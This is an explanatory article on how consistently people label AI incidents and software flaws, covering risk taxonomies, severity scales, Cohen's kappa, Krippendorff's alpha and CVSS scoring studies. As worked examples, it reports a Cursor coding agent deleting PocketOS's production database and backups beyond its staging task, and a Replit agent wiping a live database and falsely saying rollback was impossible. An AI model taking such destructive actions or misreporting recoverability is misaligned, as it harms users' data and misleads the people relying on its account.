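# How reliably people label AI failures by risk category and severity

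## What a label on an AI failure consists of, and how agreement is measured

Labelling an AI failure means sorting an event into categories and scoring its severity, so that it can be counted with others in a database, a dashboard or a regulator's file. An AI incident is an event that implicates an AI system in harm or, under some definitions, in near harm. The labeller may be an editor, a research analyst, a company's compliance officer or, increasingly, a language model. Labellers work from a risk taxonomy, which is a fixed set of categories, and usually from a codebook, which contains written definitions and rules for applying them. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different labellers give the same event the same label. AI databases measure it with statistics developed decades earlier in psychology and content analysis.

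### One incident, four judgments

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent from the company Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a firm whose software handles reservations for car-rental businesses. According to *Incident 1469* in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that editors build from news and other reports, the agent was working on a task in a staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. It used an access token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, and this also deleted the backups. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the loss severely disrupted the business for 30 hours and that the data has since been recovered.

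A labeller first has to decide whether an event counts as an incident. The AIID includes "an alleged harm or near harm event", while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires that the system's development, use or malfunction led to harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions. The PocketOS deletion meets both. If Railway had restored the volume within a minute, the AIID could still have listed the event as a near harm, but the OECD would have had reason to treat it as a hazard rather than an incident. The labeller also has to decide how many incidents to count, since one deletion hit many rental firms. The paper lists counting harm spread across many people or deployments as an unsolved problem.

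The next part of a label is the kind of harm. The OECD's incident monitor uses AI to generate its labels, and its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is labelled "economic/property" and "reputational". A labeller who thought first of the customers with missing bookings might have added a third label.

The cause is harder to label. The AIID record has machine-assigned labels for an AI cause, an unintentional outcome and "lack of capability or robustness". In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, puts more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model, because one call to Railway's programming interface could wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway acknowledged such calls ran immediately and could not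 be undone, although the same action on its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. A labeller who gives those systems similar weight could name a human cause, since people designed the interface and issued the token.

The labeller also rates severity. Nobody was hurt, the outage lasted a little over a day, and the data was restored. The event could be rated trivial or serious, depending on what the scale measures and whether the labeller scores the damage at its worst or after the repair.

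Disagreements on these four judgments accumulate. If two labellers agree on each judgment with probability 0.8, independently of the others, they will produce identical records for 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, of incidents. Real judgments are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why it matters which part of a label an agreement figure describes.

### The main schemes

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built its scheme around harm. The scheme, set out in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), requires four elements: (1) an entity that experienced (2) a harm event or harm issue (3) directly linked to the behaviour of (4) an AI system. A harm event is harm that happened, and a harm issue is harm that could reasonably have happened. A near miss is a harm issue in which the harm was imminent.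 The AI system need not be the sole cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the system had behaved differently.

CSET divides harm into tangible (injury, financial loss, damage to property) and intangible (discrimination, rights violations, loss of privacy) because different people identify tangible harm more consistently. Its own annotators disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred. In one case, an AI-driven camera at a Scottish football club kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some readers will consider this an inconvenience, and others will see distress to the referee or the fans.

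Under CSET's definitions, a deleted database like the one at PocketOS might be a financial loss, infrastructure with "diminished capability", or damage to intangible property. The OECD recorded reputational harm, but the edition that CSET applied to the AIID tracks only three kinds of intangible harm and has no separate field for reputation. Two CSET annotators classify every incident independently before peer review, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. Many of their questions allow "maybe" as well as "yes" and "no", so anyone measuring their agreement must also decide how much "maybe" differs from "yes".

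*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), which deals with technical causes. Annotators record what the system was for, such as translation, then how it was built, then what technically went wrong. Because news reports rarely contain the engineering details, annotators mark each tag as "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, they assigned an average of 3.78 failure causes per incident, and slightly more than half of all their tags were only "potential". They could also add new tags as they met new cases. The confidence markers and open list suit thin evidence, but they make agreement harder to measure because the usual statistics are designed for one label per incident from a closed list. The common workaround is to treat each tag as a separate yes-or-no question.

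The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, provides two more schemes. Its causal taxonomy classifies risks by entity (AI, human or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). Its domain taxonomy has seven domains, from discrimination and toxicity to AI system safety, failures and limitations, divided into 24 subdomains (23 in an earlier version). In the PocketOS case, an agent went beyond its task through an over-permissive interface. Under the definitions on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, this could arguably fit three subdomains. Subdomain 7.3 covers systems that fail to perform reliably, 7.1 covers systems that act in conflict with their users' goals, and 2.2 covers exploitable weaknesses in software toolchains.

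Severity is rated on a separate scale. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to classify the AIID's reports, originally used a rating from 1 to 5 for each of ten types of harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) lists five material harms: physical harm to people, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure and the environment. The other five are toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, the weakening of democratic norms, and breaches of privacy. The tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse, for a total of 13, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. MIT FutureTech, a research group, used a scale with the same origin in a survey of experts. Three of its ten columns serve as examples.

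| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to noticeable bias |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalized discrimination |
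| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or an existential threat | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression at global scale |

The financial column gives a labeller something to check, although no level covers a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. The column on differential treatment leaves more to judgement. "Systemic" appears at levels 2, 4 and 5, and two careful readers could easily draw the line between "systemic" and "widespread" discrimination in different places. Mylius also does not claim that a 3 in one column is as bad as a 3 in another. For PocketOS, the financial score depends on how much the labeller thinks 30 hours of disruption cost. An estimate below $10,000 scores a 1, and one above that scores a 2 or more.

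### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, written pₒ (the "o" stands for "observed"). It is the number of incidents to which two labellers gave the same label, divided by the number that both labelled. It is simple to understand, but it can easily overstate how reliable the labels are. Two people who toss coins to choose between "severe" and "not severe" will agree about half the time, and two people who label everything "not severe" will always agree.

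The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with pₑ, the agreement to expect if each labeller kept their own overall rate of using each label but scattered the labels at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₑ = Σ (A's share of label k × B's share of label k)

The sum is over all the labels. Kappa is 1 when the labellers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

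Take 100 invented incidents, half of which each labeller calls severe.

| Balanced sample | B: severe | B: not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: severe | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A: not severe | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The labellers agree on 40 + 40 = 80 of the 100 incidents, so pₒ is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means their agreement is 60 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

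Now take 100 incidents of which each labeller calls only ten severe.

| Rare-severe sample | B: severe | B: not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: severe | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| A: not severe | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Raw agreement has risen to 0.84. But chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, because two people who each label 90% of incidents "not severe" would agree on most of them even if they assigned the labels at random. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11.

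### The prevalence effect

Kappa can fall when one label is very common, even while raw agreement stays high. This is called the prevalence effect, and it matters for AI incidents because severe ones are rare in the databases. The first edition of the CSET taxonomy scored overall severity. Of the 99 incidents with an entry in that field on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, 46 are marked negligible and 6 severe. Scores on the tracker's scale are probably even more skewed toward "negligible", because an incident gets that score for each type of harm it isn't reported to have caused, and few incidents cause every type.

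The proportions of MIT causal labels in the AIID illustrate the effect. In one count of 988 incidents, 958 were labelled "post-deployment" for timing, while intent was split between 560 unintentional, 416 intentional and 12 other. If two labellers used the labels at those rates and agreed on 97 per cent of incidents, kappa would be 0.94 for intent, where chance agreement is about 0.50, but about 0.49 for timing, where chance agreement is 0.94.

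Kappa depends on how common severe incidents are, as well as on how accurate the labellers are. Suppose each labeller, working independently, catches 90 per cent of the truly severe incidents (their sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90 per cent of the others unmarked (their specificity). They agree on 82 per cent of incidents, whatever share of them is severe. If half the incidents are severe, kappa is 0.64. If one in twenty is, kappa drops to 0.25, though the labellers are just as accurate. A kappa from a sample chosen to include plenty of severe cases therefore cannot be used as the kappa for the whole database, and kappa alone is not enough to rank two studies with different mixes of incidents.

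The low figure is still informative, though. In the rare-severe sample, A called ten incidents severe, and B agreed on two of them. Anyone who uses the database to find severe incidents cares about those cases, and the overall agreement of 84 per cent obscures the disagreement over them. The sensible remedy is to publish the whole table, or at least the agreement for each label separately. Agreement for a label is twice the number of incidents to which both labellers gave it, divided by the sum of the times each labeller used it. In the rare-severe sample it is 4/20, or 0.20, for "severe" and 164/180, or 0.91, for "not severe". In the balanced sample it is 0.80 for both.

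### Ordered scales and more than two labellers

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike. On a five-level scale that seems wrong: a 2 against a 3 is a quibble, and a 1 against a 5 is a different reading of the event. Quadratic weighted kappa charges each disagreement by the square of its distance:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Here K is the number of levels, Oᵢⱼ is the share of incidents that A put at level i and B at level j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected there by chance. With five levels, a one-step disagreement has a weight of 1/16, a three-step disagreement 9/16, and a four-step disagreement, the largest possible, 1. Suppose two labellers each use all five levels equally often and disagree on 20 incidents in 100. Plain kappa is 0.75 no matter how far apart their labels are. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.95 if every disagreement is by one step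 and 0.55 if every disagreement is by three.

The weights assume that the levels are evenly spaced, which is questionable. In the financial column above, levels 3 and 4 together cover losses from $1 million to $10 billion. If one labeller chooses level 3 and another chooses level 4, their disagreement gets the same small penalty as a disagreement over whether a loss was $9,000 or $11,000.

Both kappas are for two labellers who have each labelled everything. Incident databases seldom work so neatly: volunteers come and go, and some incidents get three labels and others one. Klaus Krippendorff, a scholar of communication, devised a measure for such data. Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

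α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average difference between labels given to the same incident, and Dₑ is the average difference between any two labels in the whole pool. For unordered categories, the difference is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they do not; for numerical scores, it is the squared distance. To compute Dₒ, one sums the differences between every pair of labels within an incident and divides by one less than the number of labels it received, so that incidents with many labels do not dominate the average. Incidents with only one label are excluded because they have no pairs to compare. The prevalence effect influences alpha as much as it does kappa. With two labellers and no missing labels, the two measures are close, and alpha is 0.60 for the balanced sample and 0.12 for the rare-severe one.

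### What counts as good agreement

In 1977, the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published the most quoted scale for interpreting kappa. They labelled values below 0 "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and 0.81 to 1 "almost perfect". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) applied these bands to a small pilot in which two expert reviewers' severity ratings reached a weighted kappa of 0.31, or "fair". Krippendorff, who is stricter, advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80.

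Both sets of cut-offs are conventions. Landis and Koch called their own divisions arbitrary, and neither set is based on the consequences of a wrong label. They also conflict, since an agreement of 0.65 is "substantial" by one standard and too low even for tentative conclusions by the other. A researcher who wants a rough picture of which harms appear in the news can accept a lower figure than an official who must decide whether a company broke a reporting rule. A kappa value is much more informative than the adjective attached to it, and the table used to calculate it is more informative still.

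### Reliability and validity

All of these statistics measure reliability, the consistency of labels. Labellers can agree perfectly and all be wrong, so high agreement does not establish validity, which is whether the labels are right.

In July 2025 an AI agent from the coding platform Replit wiped a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* records "significant data loss", and the AI-generated rationale in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) records "permanent data loss". Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the records manually, although the agent's output had indicated that a rollback would not work. The AI Incident Database's editors noted that the claim about rollback was false, but the OECD's "permanent" was an error. An agreement statistic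 computed on "did this cause data loss?" would still have counted the two entries as a match.

Agreement is weak evidence that a label is correct when the labellers share their sources, and incident databases rely heavily on the same press coverage. The OECD's monitor, for example, made a small error when it filed the PocketOS case under the real-estate industry, apparently because its summary described PocketOS as a "rental management platform". The firm's customers rent out cars. Labellers who had only that summary might all make the same mistake.

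Disagreement is more informative about accuracy than agreement, which does not show that labels are correct. If an incident has one correct label and two labellers give different ones, at least one of them is wrong. In the balanced sample they differ on 20 incidents, so at least 20 of the 200 labels are wrong, and the labellers' average accuracy is at most 90 per cent. This reasoning assumes that a correct label exists, as it surely does for the loss in dollars. But two labellers may disagree about the referee whom the camera mistook for a ball because they have different views of what harm is. If they then agree on a label, that does not show that either had made an error.

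### Agreement with oneself

Intra-rater agreement is how consistently a labeller gives the same reports the same labels when labelling them again later. The formulas are the same, with the labeller's first pass as A and second pass as B. Intra-rater agreement helps identify why labellers disagree. If two labellers each repeat their own labels but differ from one another, they are probably interpreting the codebook differently, and clearer definitions may help. If neither can reproduce their own labels, the categories may be too vague, or the reports may have too little detail, to label consistently.

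A person who relabels an incident after two days may remember the earlier answer, which would spoil the test. After a longer wait, the facts may have changed. The OECD's entry on PocketOS is dated 27 April 2026, and by 30 April the press was reporting that the data had been restored. Someone who changed the severity score between those dates would be responding correctly to the news, so both passes have to use the same frozen set of reports.

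Language models can easily repeat a rating, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative ran each model in its pilot three times on every incident to see how often the rating stayed the same. High self-consistency is useful in a labelling tool because rerunning it will change few labels, but a consistent model can still make the same mistake every time.

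## Experiments in which professionals score the same software flaw

Security professionals have scored software flaws on a shared scale since 2005 as part of their ordinary work, with written rules for many of the difficult cases. Researchers have given large groups of people the same flaws to see whether their scores match.

The professionals in these experiments use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns several judgments about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports computer security response teams, maintains CVSS and wants scoring to be "agnostic to the individual and their organization". A bank and a software vendor should therefore give the same flaw the same score. The most detailed experiment used version 3.1, which FIRST released in 2019. Version 4.0 followed in 2023.

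### How version 3.1 turns eight judgments into a score

CVSS calls the judgments metrics. Each answer to a metric has a fixed number, except for answers to Scope, which determine the version of the formula used.

| Metric | What the labeller decides | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
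| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 for Low and High if Scope is Changed) |
| User Interaction | Whether someone other than the attacker has to take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage reaches components under a different security authority | Unchanged, Changed |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (three metrics) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

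The first four metrics give a figure for how easy the flaw is to exploit:

Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

The last three give an impact sub-score, ISS:

ISS = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)

If Scope is Unchanged, Impact is 6.42 × ISS, and the score is Impact + Exploitability. If Scope is Changed, Impact is 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵, and the score is 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability). Scores are capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0. The severity bands are None (0), Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10).

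The odd constants come from an equation that mathematicians fitted to experts' sorting of real flaws by severity, not from measurements of damage. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) tested how well the equation reflects expert opinion. Twelve of the experts who maintain CVSS ranked 66 combinations of answers that together cover 90 per cent of the flaws in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). On average, the formula's scores were 0.13 points from the nearest set of scores that fitted the experts' combined ranking, and the largest gap was 0.40 points. The formula is therefore a fair summary of the maintainers' opinion, as long as whoever fills in the eight answers gets them right.

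### One flaw, four scores

One flaw in Open edX, a platform for online courses, is a reflected cross-site scripting flaw. An attacker hides code in a link to a trustworthy website. When someone clicks the link, the code runs in their browser as if the website had sent it.

Suppose several labellers disagree only about User Interaction and Scope. They agree on the other six metrics. The attack comes over the network, has low complexity and needs no privileges, and it has a low impact on confidentiality and integrity and none on availability. The Impact Sub-Score (ISS) is then 1 − 0.78 × 0.78 × 1 = 0.3916.

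| User Interaction | Scope | Impact | Exploitability | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Unchanged | 2.514 | 2.835 | 5.4 | Medium |
| Required | Changed | 2.727 | 2.835 | 6.1 | Medium |
| None | Unchanged | 2.514 | 3.887 | 6.5 | Medium |
| None | Changed | 2.727 | 3.887 | 7.2 | High |

NVD gives a score of 6.1 because a victim has to click and the flaw is in the website while the damage happens in the browser. The lowest and highest scores differ by 1.8 points, more than four times the largest discrepancy that Mell and colleagues found in the formula itself.

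### The survey of 196 CVSS users

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked people who were using CVSS at the time to score this flaw and seven others. They recruited through personal contacts, mailing lists, Reddit and two articles in the technology press. In the winter of 2020–21, 196 people gave usable answers; on average, they had worked with CVSS for more than six years. The researchers randomly split them into groups of 97 and 99. Each group scored four flaws in random order from short written descriptions, using FIRST's online calculator.

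The researchers chose flaws they expected professionals to disagree about. They interviewed three experienced evaluators and then surveyed 18 more, eight of whom described Scope as hard to judge. They chose to focus on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, which often cause arguments at work but depend less than the other metrics on knowing the particular software. They then picked common types of flaw that give rise to those arguments. The results therefore show how much professionals disagree on cases known to be contentious, and agreement would probably be higher across all flaws. For instance, 95 of 97 participants agreed that an attacker needed no privileges to exploit one of the Cisco flaws. But participants also disagreed on a metric the researchers had not chosen, splitting 51 to 48 over the Attack Complexity of a flaw in Adobe Acrobat.

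The counts for Attack Vector and User Interaction come from the study's data file, *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*. The last column, calculated from those counts, is the chance that two participants picked at random gave the same answer.

| Flaw and metric | Answers | Finn's coefficient | Chance that two participants agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobat, Attack Vector | 59 Local, 39 Network, 1 Physical | 0.21 | 51% |
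| Chrome, Attack Vector | 70 Network, 29 Local | 0.33 | 58% |
| Banking app, Attack Vector | 66 Network, 29 Adjacent, 4 Local | 0.75 | 53% |
| Reflected cross-site scripting, User Interaction | 73 Required, 24 None | 0.25 | 62% |
| Stored cross-site scripting, User Interaction | 57 Required, 40 None | 0.02 | 51% |

The Acrobat and Chrome flaws both involve a malicious PDF, which usually arrives over the internet but takes effect when a program on the victim's computer opens it, so a labeller can reasonably argue for Network or Local. FIRST's worked examples give Local for Acrobat, which is document software, and Network for Chrome, which is a browser. Most participants gave the official answer in each case, but large minorities did not. The banking app fails to check that it is connected to the bank's real server, so an attacker can intercept the connection between the two. Some participants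 assumed that the attacker would have to be on the same local network as the victim, but FIRST advises choosing Network.

In stored cross-site scripting, the malicious code sits on the website itself and runs for anyone who opens the page, with no special link to click. Participants disagreed about whether opening the page counts as user interaction. FIRST counts it as user interaction in its examples. Just under 59 per cent of participants gave that answer, and the rest chose None. Agreement was only slightly higher than if each participant had tossed a coin.

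### Why similar splits get different coefficients

The banking app and Chrome have similar splits, yet their coefficients are 0.75 and 0.33. This is because of how Finn's coefficient works. It compares the variance of the answers with the variance to expect if participants chose every available answer equally often:

F = 1 − observed variance / chance variance, where chance variance = (K² − 1) / 12 for K possible answers

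The researchers needed to measure agreement on one flaw at a time. Krippendorff's alpha does not work for this, because its value for a single item is 0 unless everyone agrees.

Finn's coefficient treats the answers as evenly spaced steps. The Attack Vector answers Network, Adjacent, Local and Physical become 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a disagreement between Network and Local spans two steps and counts four times as much as one between Network and Adjacent. The coefficient also depends on the number of possible answers, because chance variance is 1.25 for Attack Vector but only 0.25 for a metric with two answers. If 99 people split 70 to 29, the coefficient is 0.83 when the split is between Network and Adjacent, 0.33 when it is between Network and Local, and 0.16 on a two-answer metric such as Scope.

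The even spacing does not match the CVSS formula, which gives Network a weight of 0.85, Adjacent 0.62 and Local 0.55, so most of the drop from Network to Local occurs between Network and Adjacent. With NVD's other answers for the banking app, the score is 7.4 for Network, 6.8 for Adjacent and 6.7 for Local. Disagreement about the metric with the highest coefficient in the table therefore moves this flaw from High to Medium. For Acrobat, whose coefficient is only 0.21, choosing Network instead of Local raises the score from 7.8 to 8.8, but both scores are High.

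### Scope

Participants judged Scope for all eight flaws. The researchers calculated agreement for five of them, and every coefficient was below 0.1. Participants chose Unchanged over Changed for all five, by 59 to 38 per cent for both kinds of cross-site scripting, 63 to 34 for a flaw that lets an administrator send unauthorised commands to a Cisco product's database, 60 to 39 for Acrobat and 62 to 37 for Chrome. Between 76 and 86 per cent chose Unchanged for the other three flaws.

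Participants' answers on Scope split in nearly the same way for all five flaws, which is more striking than the low coefficients. By the researchers' reading of FIRST's examples, the right answer is Changed for the two cross-site scripting flaws and Unchanged for the Cisco database, Acrobat and Chrome flaws. Yet between 61 and 65 per cent of participants chose Unchanged for each flaw, so an answer gave almost no information about which flaw the participant was scoring. One participant wrote that asking 10 people for their opinion gets "10 coin tosses". Krippendorff's alpha, calculated from the published counts for these flaws, is −0.01.

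### What happened to the severity bands

A disagreement over a metric does not always change the band, and participants also disagreed about metrics that the study was not designed to test. The next table shows where the final scores fell. Its reference scores come from NVD, except those for Acrobat and Chrome, which come from FIRST's examples. The last column is again calculated from the published counts.

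| Flaw | Reference score | None | Low | Medium | High | Critical | Chance that two participants agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open edX, reflected cross-site scripting | 6.1 | 3 | 3 | 49 | 31 | 11 | 37% |
| Open edX, stored cross-site scripting | 5.4 | 1 | 3 | 44 | 37 | 12 | 36% |
| Cisco, database commands | 7.2 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 52 | 20 | 39% |
| Cisco, server version revealed | 5.3 | 9 | 6 | 68 | 11 | 3 | 51% |
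| Acrobat, malicious PDF | 7.8 | 0 | 2 | 25 | 65 | 7 | 50% |
| Chrome, malicious PDF | 8.8 | 3 | 2 | 21 | 64 | 9 | 47% |
| Banking app, server not checked | 7.4 | 0 | 4 | 44 | 41 | 10 | 37% |
| Synology router, unprotected cookie | 6.1 | 7 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 2 | 32% |

Participants' ratings of reflected cross-site scripting fell in all five severity bands. NVD scores it 6.1. Changing only the User Interaction and Scope answers can raise that score to at most 7.2, but changing the confidentiality and integrity impacts from Low to High raises it to 9.3, which is Critical. Thirty-five participants rated the confidentiality impact High, and 34 rated the integrity impact High.

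The researchers describe the revealed server version and the unprotected cookie as security deficiencies, which make other attacks easier but do no damage by themselves. By FIRST's rules, their severity should therefore be None. Few participants gave that rating, and the formula offers few intermediate scores. For the server version, a Low impact on confidentiality gives 5.3, and no impact gives 0. One participant admitted choosing Physical as the attack vector to force a Low score, a change that would lower this flaw's score from 5.3 to 2.4. Such choices can matter because payment-card rules require merchants to have no flaws that score above 4, as Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020) note in *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*.

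### The same people nine months later

In autumn 2021, 59 of the participants took a second survey. Each rescored two flaws from the first survey and scored two unfamiliar ones, included as distractors. Wunder and colleagues report that 68 per cent of them gave a different severity rating than before.

That figure is the share of people who changed at least one of their two ratings. Single ratings changed less often, in 51 of 118 cases, or 43 per cent. The band changed in 11 of 32 cases for the server version, 13 of 32 for stored cross-site scripting, 12 of 27 for Acrobat and 15 of 27 for the cookie, a range of 34 to 56 per cent. If each rating had a 43 per cent chance of changing, independently of the other, about 68 per cent of people would change at least one. Twenty-seven changes were upward and 24 downward, so the participants had not become noticeably stricter or more lenient.

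The 59 participants who repeated their ratings agreed with themselves more than participants in the first survey had agreed with each other. For stored cross-site scripting, 59 per cent of repeat ratings stayed in the same band, compared with a 36 per cent chance that two different people would agree. This suggests that people have settled but differing views about that flaw. For Acrobat, the figures are 56 and 50 per cent, so most of the disagreement could come from people who would not give the same answer twice. The comparison is rough because the 59 were volunteers and because the researchers chose these two flaws for having more varied answers than the related flaws.

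### What predicted accuracy

To measure accuracy, Wunder and colleagues took the correct answers on the contested metrics, five for each group, from similar cases in FIRST's examples. The group that scored the Open edX and Cisco flaws had only two options for each answer and got fewer than three of the five right on average, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

The researchers used a regression to test which personal factors were associated with accuracy. The strongest was knowledge of the rules, measured with seven questions about specific cases in FIRST's documents. Participants who consulted those documents while scoring were also more accurate. Neither years of experience with CVSS nor people's own estimates of how well they knew the documents had a detectable association with accuracy. FIRST's training courses showed no effect either, but only about a dozen participants had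 taken one, too few for a useful test. Together, the factors explained about 12 per cent of the variation in accuracy. People who look things up may also be more careful in other ways, so the result does not prove that making everyone read the documents would help much.

About 30 per cent of participants had never consulted FIRST's documents, and only about a quarter used them during assessments. Their answers to the seven questions show that many applied different rules. FIRST tells labellers to assume the reasonable worst case when they judge impact, but only 65 of the 196 did so, while 121 said they considered a realistic scenario. Two people who understand a flaw in the same way can still score it differently if one imagines the worst case and the other a typical one. When judging Availability, 112 participants included access to data, though FIRST's rule covers only the performance and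 operation of the affected component.

### Two earlier studies

In a survey published in 2015, Holm and Afridi had 384 participants score flaws using CVSS version 2. According to Wunder and colleagues, each person scored the same three flaws and seven more drawn at random from NVD, and 38 per cent of the evaluations differed in severity from NVD's. The equivalent figure for the eight flaws in the newer survey, calculated from its published counts, is 45 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because NVD sorted version 2 scores into only three bands, which makes a match easier, and Holm and Afridi did not restrict themselves to flaws that people argue about. Still, their result suggests that the choice of difficult cases does not explain all of the disagreement in the newer survey.

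Allodi and colleagues tested how much expertise matters by giving 30 flaws to 35 computer science students without security training, 19 security students and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. None had used CVSS version 3 to score flaws before, so all attended the same introductory seminar. They then had 90 minutes to score the flaws from short descriptions alone. The researchers compared their answers with those of the expert group that designs CVSS. They left out Scope because even the designers had trouble identifying its correct value.

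For one of the 30 flaws, in a Windows program for editing fax cover pages, Allodi and colleagues show the answers of one randomly chosen person from each group. The computer science student was confident but got all seven metrics wrong. The security student and the professional each made one mistake. If Scope is Unchanged, the experts' answers produce a score of 7.8, which is in the High band. The security student's and the professional's answers produce 7.3 and 8.4, which are also High, and the computer science student's produce 5.0, which is Medium.

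Across all the flaws, the professionals had lower odds of error than the computer science students on all seven metrics. The security students did better than the computer science students on four of them. The professionals had no clear overall advantage over the security students, although they made fewer mistakes on User Interaction. Among the professionals, each extra year of experience was associated with 14 per cent lower odds of error on User Interaction and 20 per cent lower odds on Privileges Required, but had no clear effect on the other five metrics. Familiarity with attack techniques roughly halved the odds of error on Attack Vector and Attack Complexity.

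The two studies' findings on experience conflict less than Wunder and colleagues suggest. Allodi and colleagues found an effect of years of experience on only two metrics, and only 13 of their professionals had filled in the questionnaire about their background. Their participants were also new to CVSS version 3, whereas Wunder and colleagues surveyed people who already used CVSS at work. Security knowledge probably helps a beginner understand what an attack involves, but it is less useful for deciding whether opening a web page counts as user interaction, because that depends on a convention scorers have to look up.

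### The case for CVSS

Most of the people who gave these inconsistent answers like CVSS. In the survey's data file, 157 of the 196 participants agreed that it helps in assessing vulnerabilities, and 142 wanted to keep using it. Although 169 agreed that scores differ depending on who calculates them, only 97 thought there was too much inconsistency. Several valued CVSS as a common language for telling customers how serious a problem is. One wrote, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring." This distinction is sensible because the answers behind a score show where two labellers differ, which a rating of "High" alone does not. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the answers too. Other critics would replace the number with a decision tree.

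Scoring flaws in the experiment was also harder than scoring them at work in some ways. At work, evaluators usually know more about a flaw than a short description includes, and more than half of the participants said that colleagues always or often review their scores. Of the 97 people who scored the reflected cross-site scripting flaw, 55 did not know what Open edX does. But unfamiliarity cannot explain the results for Acrobat. Only three of 99 participants did not know what that program does, and 83 found the description clear, yet they still split 59 to 39 on Attack Vector and 60 to 39 on Scope. Review by colleagues may make scores more consistent within a company, but not necessarily between companies, since each could interpret the rules differently. Comparisons of public databases are a better test of consistency between companies.

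### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST redesigned two of the three contested metrics in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023). User Interaction has three answers instead of two. Passive covers involuntary involvement, such as opening a page that contains malicious code, and the specification lists most stored cross-site scripting as an example. Passive also covers apps that send traffic over a compromised network, which should help with flaws like the one in the banking app, where participants had split 53 to 46 over whether any user interaction was necessary. Active covers deliberate steps, such as those in reflected cross-site scripting.

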